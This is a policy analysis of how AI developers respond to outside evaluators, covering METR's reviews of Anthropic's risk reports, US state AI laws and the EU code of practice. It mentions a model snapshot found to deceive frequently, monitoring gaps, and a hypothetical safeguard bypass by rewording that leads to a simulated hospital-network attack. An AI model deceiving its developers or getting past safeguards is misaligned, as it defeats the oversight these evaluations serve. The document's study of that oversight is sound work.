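Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable of catastrophic damage, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

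This agreement is weaker than the word "low" suggests. If a model is safe mainly because it lacks some ability, the reassurance lasts only until a later model has that ability, and Anthropic was releasing more capable models every few months.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In 2025, METR had thought the redacted passages would have added little to the public's understanding. This time, the public report alone would have given readers too favourable an impression, and they could have learned this only from METR's review.

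### November 2026: how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

The August report also covered the question METR had raised in May. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

METR had much better access for this assessment than for the October review. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. They also got company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic gave up any veto over their published risk analysis. A Japanese news report, Kanehiro Akinai's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), describes these terms.

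On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the finding with Dario Amodei's public calls to slow down.

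METR also concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. The two figures do not directly contradict each other, because Anthropic had compared its research progress with what it would have been without AI tools, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. METR's assessment also extended into October, when Anthropic was using newer models.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because such a threshold is meant to come well before a catastrophe. A missed warning would still be serious because the company would have less time to prepare.

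Anthropic moved part of the way towards METR's view on 10 November, when it stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's point was about models that Anthropic already had in July, so the company did not accept that it had failed to recognise this earlier. The filing came five days after METR's reports, which probably had some influence, but Anthropic may already have been reconsidering.

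### More access, more redactions

METR saw more of Anthropic by the end of the year than at the beginning, and Anthropic gave up its power to veto METR's work. But Anthropic also removed more from the last assessment than from any earlier one.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, some test data, checklist answers and one staff interview | Review before publication | No changes |
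| March 2026, written reviews | Unredacted report, internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction, and a veto over publication | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about training |
| May 2026 | Internal supplement, including the survey questions | Redaction and a veto | No redactions |
| October 2026 | Internal version of the August report | Redaction and a veto | No redactions, but minor edits after Anthropic's comments |
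| November 2026, speed-up assessment | Private version of the August report and extensive internal data | Redaction of any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic's veto over publication of METR's reviews may have been less dangerous than it looks. In March and May, METR was allowed to tell people that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if a review never appeared. Anthropic also allowed METR to publish some severe criticism. Still, METR wanted future agreements to let Anthropic redact parts of a review but not block it.

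The November redactions are harder to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable because detailed evidence about what speeds up AI research might help competitors speed up their own. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

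Outside readers cannot weigh the redacted evidence themselves, though doing so would have helped in this case. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned in September that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. She noted that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough for anyone to verify. Under those conditions, an evaluator's conclusion is partly an opinion, so other experts need to see the evidence to form their own.

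### Documents, practice and release

Most of the changes that outsiders can trace to METR are corrections to documents. Anthropic revised what it had written about training pressure in 2025. When it revised the Opus 4.6 report, it removed eight numbered issues and another that was already mostly settled in private. METR then expected two more corrections to the survey results. These changes are the best documented because METR compared versions and published the differences.

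The record contains fewer changes to practice. Anthropic closed the monitoring gap, and after finding the fourth incident it searched far more transcripts. Cotra also notes that Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, but the slowdown followed the incidents themselves, and METR's reviews may not have influenced it.

Promised changes are the hardest to track. In 2025, METR advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' reasoning, and found it promising that the company had suggested steps in that direction. Yet Mowshowitz's list of disclosures in the August 2026 report includes Anthropic exposing the models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot" and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Some of this may have happened before METR gave its advice. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these problems, but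 good intentions had clearly not been enough to solve either of them.

No release decision in this record changed because of METR. Anthropic kept Model 2 for internal use, but Mowshowitz suggested several possible reasons, including that the company might have built it for specialised internal tasks.

METR never advised Anthropic against a release in these reviews, and it agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. It also began its work on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 after those models were public. The reviews therefore show how Anthropic responds when a reviewer criticises its reasoning but accepts its conclusion, but not how it would respond if METR told it before a launch that the risk was too high.

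In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR argued that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment risk than assessments of a single model at its public release. That makes sense when developers use powerful models internally for months or never release them. But a reviewer on a regular schedule will often have nothing due in the week when the company decides whether to launch, so regular reviews may be even less likely to affect that decision.

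## What do voluntary commitments and US state laws require?

Anthropic voluntarily corrected its risk reports after METR's reviews, and OpenAI voluntarily answered the gpt-oss reviewers. Developers have made public promises about outside testing since 2023, and California, New York and Illinois have turned some of those promises into law. Many provisions in these commitments and laws cover testing models and publishing results, but none requires a developer to answer an outside evaluator who reports a problem.

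### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts probe major new models for weaknesses before release. They also promised to publish reports on those models' safety tests and important limitations, and to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, for example by paying rewards.

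A company could keep all of these promises and still never reply to an evaluator. For example, it could invite an expert, receive a worrying report, and publish a general account of its testing on release day.

The companies that signed a second set of commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further by agreeing to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Under this promise, an evaluator's finding that a model has crossed a threshold should in principle stop its release. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed one. The companies agreed only to consider outside evaluations where appropriate, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders took part in assessing risks.

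### What the safety frameworks promise

The current frameworks are no firmer. In the clauses that Charnock and colleagues collected, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation only "as appropriate", and OpenAI only "when available and feasible". Google's clause also makes the evaluations part of the company's risk assessments, but Google still decides how much weight they get. All three clauses address whether an evaluation happens, but not the developer's reply to the evaluator.

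The qualifiers have some justification, because good evaluators are scarce and a developer that promised an outside test of every model might have to hold back a harmless one or accept a rushed assessment. But the qualifiers also make the promise very hard to break. When Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute in September 2026, it could have said that American organisations had tested the model and that a British test was not appropriate. Nobody outside the company could have shown that withholding the model violated the clause.

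### Did the companies keep their promises?

Two studies have scored companies on their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

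In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the promises that 12 companies made in their safety frameworks. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

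Those scores are low, but the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already committed to. A company that matched the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for risk governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Combining the best existing commitments in that area would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%.

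The governance scores matter most to an evaluator with a concern. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to receive findings and be accountable for the company's response. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. Three other companies mentioned a similar role, and the median score on this criterion was zero. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors. At most of these companies, an evaluator who read the framework would not learn who should receive the report.

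One of the 65 criteria covers a promise not to interfere with outside findings. Such a promise would have helped METR, which needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its post on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It would not prevent a developer from letting an evaluator publish freely and then ignoring the findings.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. They concluded that the frameworks are probably more useful to companies for planning than to outsiders for holding companies accountable. Their scores are from 2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since issued newer versions of their frameworks, so the ranking may have changed.

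Both studies measure what companies disclose, not what they do. For example, the 11 companies that scored zero for weight security presumably do protect their model weights, which are some of their most valuable property, but publish little about how, partly because the details would help a thief. A company could also score well on a carefully written policy that its engineers ignore. Stelling and colleagues list among their study's limitations that written commitments may not match practice and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

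The objection is strong against using the scores to decide which company is safest, but weaker on outside findings. OpenAI gave the gpt-oss reviewers reasons for every recommendation it rejected, but published only three of those reasons. A study that relied on public documents would have given OpenAI little credit for the other eight, which would be fair if the study aimed to find out what the public could check.

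### California and New York

California's SB 53 was the first of the three state laws. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply only to "large frontier developers", meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

According to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Before or when it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and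 "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

This makes some disclosure compulsory, but the developer writes the summary. If an outside test was part of the assessment under the developer's framework, the results belong in the report. The developer could probably describe the evaluators' involvement just by naming the organisations and the number of days each had, and it does not have to include what they recommended. It may also publish the report at the same time as the model, which leaves no time for anyone to react before release.

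The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading its developer's or user's control. Apollo's advice against deploying the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot might have fallen outside this definition, because Apollo found frequent deception but did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe. The unease of OpenAI's testers about the GPT-4o update would almost certainly have fallen outside it.

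An evaluator's result can also fall outside incident-reporting rules. One kind of "critical safety incident" is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is sensible, because otherwise every good test of scheming could trigger a report to the state. But it also means officials will not learn through incident reports about the most alarming thing an evaluator is likely to find.

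The ban on misleading statements may help evaluators more. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If an evaluator finds that a model can guide a novice through building a biological weapon, and the developer then writes that testing found no serious concerns, the evaluator's private report would be strong evidence against the developer. A developer that has received such a report therefore has a legal reason to be careful about what it publishes, though it could still publish very little.

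New York's law is now much the same as California's. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment brought the act closer to California's law, partly by defining large developers by their revenue. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

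The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same summaries of risk assessments, results and third-party involvement as California's law, and it also doesn't require developers to respond to the evaluators. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, while California requires only a description of their approach. That might make a clause like "as appropriate" harder to defend.

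New York's law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer it. The office can write rules, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. This wording looks broad enough for the office to require, without new legislation, that a developer publish its response to each outside recommendation. Developers would probably dispute that reading, but among existing state powers, this one is the most promising way to require a response.

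### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It uses the same template as the other two state laws but also requires a yearly independent audit, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as the only such requirement in any American AI law.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts on frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

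The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. If the developer has materially deviated from them, the report must describe and explain the deviation and its rationale, and include any recommendations for improvement. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority.

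Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. It may redact only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and not to avoid embarrassment. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those reasons allow. These terms are better than those METR had for several of its reviews.

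Illinois will have outside recommendations that the public can read, which is an advance, but the law does not require the developer to respond to them. The closest thing to a response is the explanation of each deviation, which the auditor will presumably have to get from the company. A developer that disagreed with a recommendation could publish the report on day 30 and do nothing more. Next year's auditor might well raise the matter again, as METR did with Anthropic, but only if the developer hired the same firm or the new one read the old report.

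The audit also differs from testing a model. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes audits that confirm a company's compliance with its own standards. In such an audit, an auditor could find a developer fully compliant with a weak framework. The auditor need not run any tests on a model, and because the audit is yearly, it may come many months after a particular release.

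WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, complained during the debate that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Lawmakers then added rules on who could do the work and what the audit should include. TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected. Curran seems to have been satisfied, since LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists him as a chief co-sponsor from 27 May, the day the House passed the bill by 110 votes to none.

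The Act leaves open whether an ordinary customer relationship counts as a financial interest, which could matter if a firm like Apollo sold safety tools to a company it wanted to audit. The developer also still chooses the auditor, so it may not rehire a strict one.

### Employees get an answer

Illinois requires large developers to respond to concerns from one group, employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer must give these employees a way to report anonymously if they believe in good faith that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. It must then send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the concerns and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

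California's law has a similar procedure, with regular updates to the whistleblower, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). New York's amended article has no section on whistleblowers.

This procedure is very close to the reply, schedule and route to the board that Charnock and colleagues propose for outside evaluators, but the laws give it only to employees. If an employee and an outside evaluator found the same dangerous fault, the employee could demand monthly updates, while the evaluator would have to rely on its contract. The updates are private, so the public would learn nothing in either case. Still, lawmakers evidently thought it practical for a company to explain what it has done about a serious concern, and extending the procedure to evaluators under contract would be a modest change.

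### When a promise becomes enforceable

All three laws penalise a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This could matter more to evaluators than the disclosure rules do. If a developer promised in its framework to answer every outside recommendation in writing within 30 days, failing to do so would violate state law. In Illinois, the auditor would also check whether the developer had kept that promise.

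| Law | Must the developer disclose outside findings? | Must it answer them? | Who can seek a penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In summary, if they are part of its catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | No | Attorney General, up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
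| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, plus a redacted yearly audit report | No | Attorney General, with the same limits as New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

Developers write their own frameworks, and because they can be fined for breaking precise promises, they have a reason to make vague ones. Wording such as "as appropriate" lowers their risk of a fine. To penalise OpenAI for skipping an outside evaluation, an Attorney General would have to show that one had been available and feasible. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework in California.

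The laws discourage companies from quietly weakening their promises. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This addresses Stelling and colleagues' complaint about unexplained changes, though even a poor justification would satisfy the rule.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation seems unlikely to encourage compliance through the money alone, although Data Privacy and Security Insider considers it high and likely to have that effect. These penalties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for a single violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer would probably worry more about publicity from a state lawsuit. New York and Illinois also rule out private lawsuits under their laws, so an evaluator whose findings a developer had misrepresented could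 complain to the Attorney General but could not sue under either Act.

### Could federal law replace the state laws?

Federal action could override the three state laws, but had not done so by early December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the three laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

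Members of Congress have drafted bills that would override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. DLA Piper describes what appears to be the same draft, under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. This would address the worry about unqualified auditors better than Illinois's law does. A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

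The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. If Congress passed a three-year override in 2027 that covered them, no developer would have to undergo one until about 2030. If Congress instead passed a law with equivalent rules on independent audits and incident reports, Illinois would let developers comply with that law in place of its own.

OpenAI wants federal rules to replace the differing state laws, according to Gao Ya (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Anthropic opposes overriding the state laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong.

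The only new federal arrangement is a voluntary testing framework that the administration completed in August but has not published. Gao reports that officials showed the details only to companies at a White House meeting, and that the framework excludes open-weight models for now. An open-weight successor to gpt-oss-120b would therefore not be covered, even though its developer could not withdraw the model after release. The public cannot tell whether the framework includes any duty to respond to the government's testers.

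Federal policy has also changed quickly. On the day he returned to office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order requiring AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results. A duty in a state statute is harder to remove than one in an executive order, which is one reason the statute's exact wording matters.

### The four questions

An evaluator might tell a large developer, two weeks before a launch, that its model gives novices expert-level help with a biological weapon, and recommend a stronger filter. The state laws cover this kind of finding best because the danger is clearly catastrophic.

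Under the voluntary commitments and the frameworks, whether an evaluator's concern is published depends on what the developer chooses to put in its system card and what the evaluator's contract allows. State law goes further and requires the developer to summarise the test result by the day of release if the test was part of the developer's own risk assessment. The developer can still leave out the evaluator's recommendation, and the laws do not release the evaluator from a confidentiality agreement.

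**Must the developer answer the evaluator's concerns?** No, neither requires it to. The developer could promise an answer in its framework, and the state could then penalise it for breaking that promise. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make no such promise in their clauses on outside evaluators.

The developer's response to an evaluator's recommendation may be published in part. The transparency report must summarise "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of the framework, which might include a filter added on the evaluator's recommendation. The developer would not have to disclose that an outside evaluator's finding had prompted the change. If it rejected the recommendation, it would not have to publish a reason.

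California and New York law does not require anyone besides the developer to check the change. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor would examine whether the developer had followed its own framework. If the framework required a retest after every serious finding, the auditor could check that one had taken place. If it didn't, the auditor could approve the company's procedures even if no one had tested the filter.

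## What does the EU code of practice add?

The three state laws require a large developer to disclose roughly how outsiders took part in its risk assessments, but not to respond to them. The EU's code of practice gives the public less information than those laws do, but gives a regulator much more. A developer that signs the code agrees to explain to the AI Office whether and how outside evaluators influenced its decision to release a model. This comes closer to a duty to answer the evaluator than anything in the state laws, though it is not quite one.

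### A voluntary code under a binding law

The EU's AI Act binds every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether or not it signs the code of practice. Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security. Their developers must evaluate them, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article does not specify how much testing is enough or who should do it.

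*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, supplies that detail in ten commitments on safety and security. A developer can also show that it complies with the Act without following the code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A signatory that breaks the code does not automatically break the law, but it loses its simplest evidence that it is meeting Article 55. The Commission can fine it if it fails to meet that article.

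*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is the most prominent developer that did not sign. Article 55 still applies to Meta, but Meta has not promised to use outside evaluators as the code describes. The Commission has said that it will trust signatories more and send non-signatories more requests for information.

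### When outsiders must test a model

Before releasing a model that may pose systemic risk, a signatory must run its own tests and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. This requirement is much firmer than the heavily qualified promises in the companies' own frameworks.

Signatories must always consider four dangers: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The code lists deception as one cause of losing control. Apollo's warning about the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot might have fallen outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the code would probably have covered it.

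One of the two exemptions in Appendix 3.5 of the code lets a signatory skip outside evaluation if its new model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. To qualify, the signatory must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, though the signatory may disregard small gains that add no real danger. A cheaper, weaker version of an existing model would often qualify, but a new flagship model rarely would, because developers usually release flagship models for their greater abilities.

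The earlier model must normally have gone through the code's full risk assessment, but a model already on the market when the code appeared in July 2025 also qualifies. A developer could therefore skip outside testing of a new model by comparing it with an old one that no outsider had tested, as long as the developer knew the old model well and had no reason to think its risks were unacceptable.

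The other exemption applies when a developer searches early for a qualified evaluator and can't appoint one. Samwald and colleagues give a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A developer that uses this exemption must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it judges the risk. The think tank interface had argued for a nearly identical rule, with outside assessment by default and an exemption only after a four-week search.

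This exemption is reasonable while good evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offered bad terms might also find nobody willing and so qualify for it. The code reduces that danger by requiring developers to give evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time. As an example, it says at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. Both tests were very short if 20 days is normally right, but because that figure is only an example, neither is necessarily a breach, and other evaluators may have had longer.

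The code protects evaluators more strongly after a release. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing, and they can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when the findings would help attackers.

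That time limit appears only in the measure on monitoring released models. An evaluator that works before release still depends mainly on its contract, though the code requires that it reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. It is debatable whether a contract like the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which required OpenAI's approval of METR's post, would meet that condition.

### What goes into the Model Report

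A signatory uses the Model Report to explain to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. The report must include all evaluation results that matter for understanding those risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more samples, which gives it some way to check whether the developer's summary is fair.

In the report, the developer must also explain why it chose its outside evaluators and describe the access and resources they had. It can let the evaluators send this description directly to the Office, which would be better because an evaluator that had too little time could say so itself. The developer must attach any available evaluator reports, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. If it used no outside evaluator, it must show that one of the exemptions applied.

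The developer must then describe how it decided to go ahead, including "whether and how input from independent external evaluators" informed the decision. A developer that ignored an evaluator would have to admit this to a regulator or mislead it. But the developer has to explain only the decision, and does not have to answer each of the evaluator's recommendations. OpenAI received 22 recommendations on gpt-oss-120b, and under this wording it could perhaps have dealt with all of them in a paragraph.

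The code also requires signatories to describe in their safety frameworks how input from outsiders such as governments affects their release decisions, but this requirement excludes the results of independent evaluations. A developer therefore doesn't have to commit in advance to any procedure for handling an adverse finding. It explains what it did only afterwards, when it has an incentive to present the decision as sound.

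The Office receives the Model Report by the day of release, redacted only where national security law requires it. If the Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the reasons for going ahead but need not include the evaluators' reports. So for up to three weeks after a release, the Office might have only the developer's account of an evaluator's objection.

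The public may see very little of this. Signatories must publish a summarised Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive material. The summary needs high-level descriptions of the results and protections, but it need not mention outside evaluators. California's law requires less explanation, but it does require developers to publish how far outside evaluators were involved.

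Mistral, for example, signed the code, but the summer's AI Safety Index found no named outside testers for Mistral Large 3. Mistral may have relied on an exemption or named its evaluators only to the AI Office, or the model may not count as posing systemic risk. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, or whether Mistral broke its commitments under the code.

### Following one adverse finding

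Suppose an evaluator tests a model a month before its planned release. It finds that simply rewording a request gets past the safeguards, and that the model then carries out most of an attack on a simulated hospital network. The evaluator recommends a fix and asks to retest the model before release.

Under the code, an evaluator should at least be able to find the right person to tell. Each signatory is expected to make an executive responsible for monitoring risk, and that executive should not also run research or product development. The rules are simpler for smaller companies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must set out these responsibilities in their frameworks. This improves on the frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025, most of which named no such executive.

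| Stage | What the developer must do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator reports the finding | Take it into account in the risk assessment | Whether to reply to the evaluator |
| The developer judges the risk | Apply its published criteria with a margin for error | Where to set the criteria, and whether the model meets them |
| It judges the risk unacceptable | Hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add protections and assess it again | Which protections to add |
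| It judges the risk acceptable | Justify this in detail to the AI Office, and explain how the evaluator's input informed the decision | Whether to discuss the particular recommendation |
| It releases the model | Send the Model Report, or an interim version | Whether to tell the evaluator what the report contains |
| It informs the public | Publish a summary if the risks make this necessary | Whether to mention the evaluator's concern |

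The code's requirements depend mostly on how the developer judges the risk. If it decides that the risk is unacceptable, it must analyse the risk again after the repair, and that analysis normally includes outside evaluation. There is a good case that the code then requires an outsider to test the repaired safeguard, since evaluations must cover how well the protections work. But the developer doesn't have to repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and it might argue that the outside test is one of them.

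A developer can avoid a second round by deciding that the risk was acceptable from the start and describing the repair as an extra precaution. It would still have to justify that decision to the Office, and the evaluator's report might make this hard.

If the model attacked a real hospital, the rules would be much stricter. For a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved, including what it has done or plans to do in response. It must then update the Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and later provide an analysis of the cause. Developers could respond to serious findings from evaluators on a similar schedule, before anyone is hurt.

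### What the AI Office can do with the report

The AI Office doesn't approve models before release, so the developer in this example could launch on the planned date. But since 2 August 2026, the Office has had powers to act after a release. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can require documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is insufficient or its scientific advisers have raised an alarm. The developer must give the Office or its experts access, which can include source code.

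Draft rules from 2026 would define that access. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed the draft because it covered model weights, the systems that host a model, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. Unlike METR and the UK institute, a government evaluator with those rights would not depend on the developer's invitation.

Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw or recall it. An outside evaluator's report can start the process, but the Office can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, that is far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

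A recall is much less useful for an open-weight model like gpt-oss-120b. The Office would have to influence the decision before release, when the developer does not need its approval.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers to follow if the dialogues are not enough. Officials had been holding these dialogues since 2025 and expected to intensify them after August.

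Dialogue lets an engineer at the Office ask a developer about a weak safeguard within days, and the developer may answer more openly if it isn't preparing for a legal case. But the talks are private, so an evaluator may never learn whether anyone raised its concern. Christoph warns that if these dialogues produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the Office is reluctant to confront them.

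If a developer promises during a formal dialogue to deal with a systemic risk, the Act lets the Commission make the promise legally binding and close the matter. A promise to repair a safeguard and let an outsider retest it would then be much stronger than the same promise in a system card.

### The scientific panel's alerts

The AI Office has its own advisers who cannot block anything. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The regulation that established the panel, published on EUR-Lex, assigns it to support enforcement and advise the Office.

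Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its reasons. The alert allows the Office to use its powers to investigate, including by evaluating the model, but does not require it to.

The panel's relationship to the Office is therefore much like an outside evaluator's relationship to a developer. Its advantages are that its members don't need an AI company to invite them back and that the Office has no product to sell. Signatories must also consider relevant information from the panel when they identify a model's risks.

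An evaluator that thinks a developer has ignored its concerns may be able to report them directly to the Office. The Office has opened a confidential whistleblower channel for people who work with developers of general-purpose models, which seems to include evaluators under contract. This channel would resemble the government route that Charnock and colleagues recommend for serious unresolved concerns, although the Commission did not promise in its announcement to answer whistleblowers.

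### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55.

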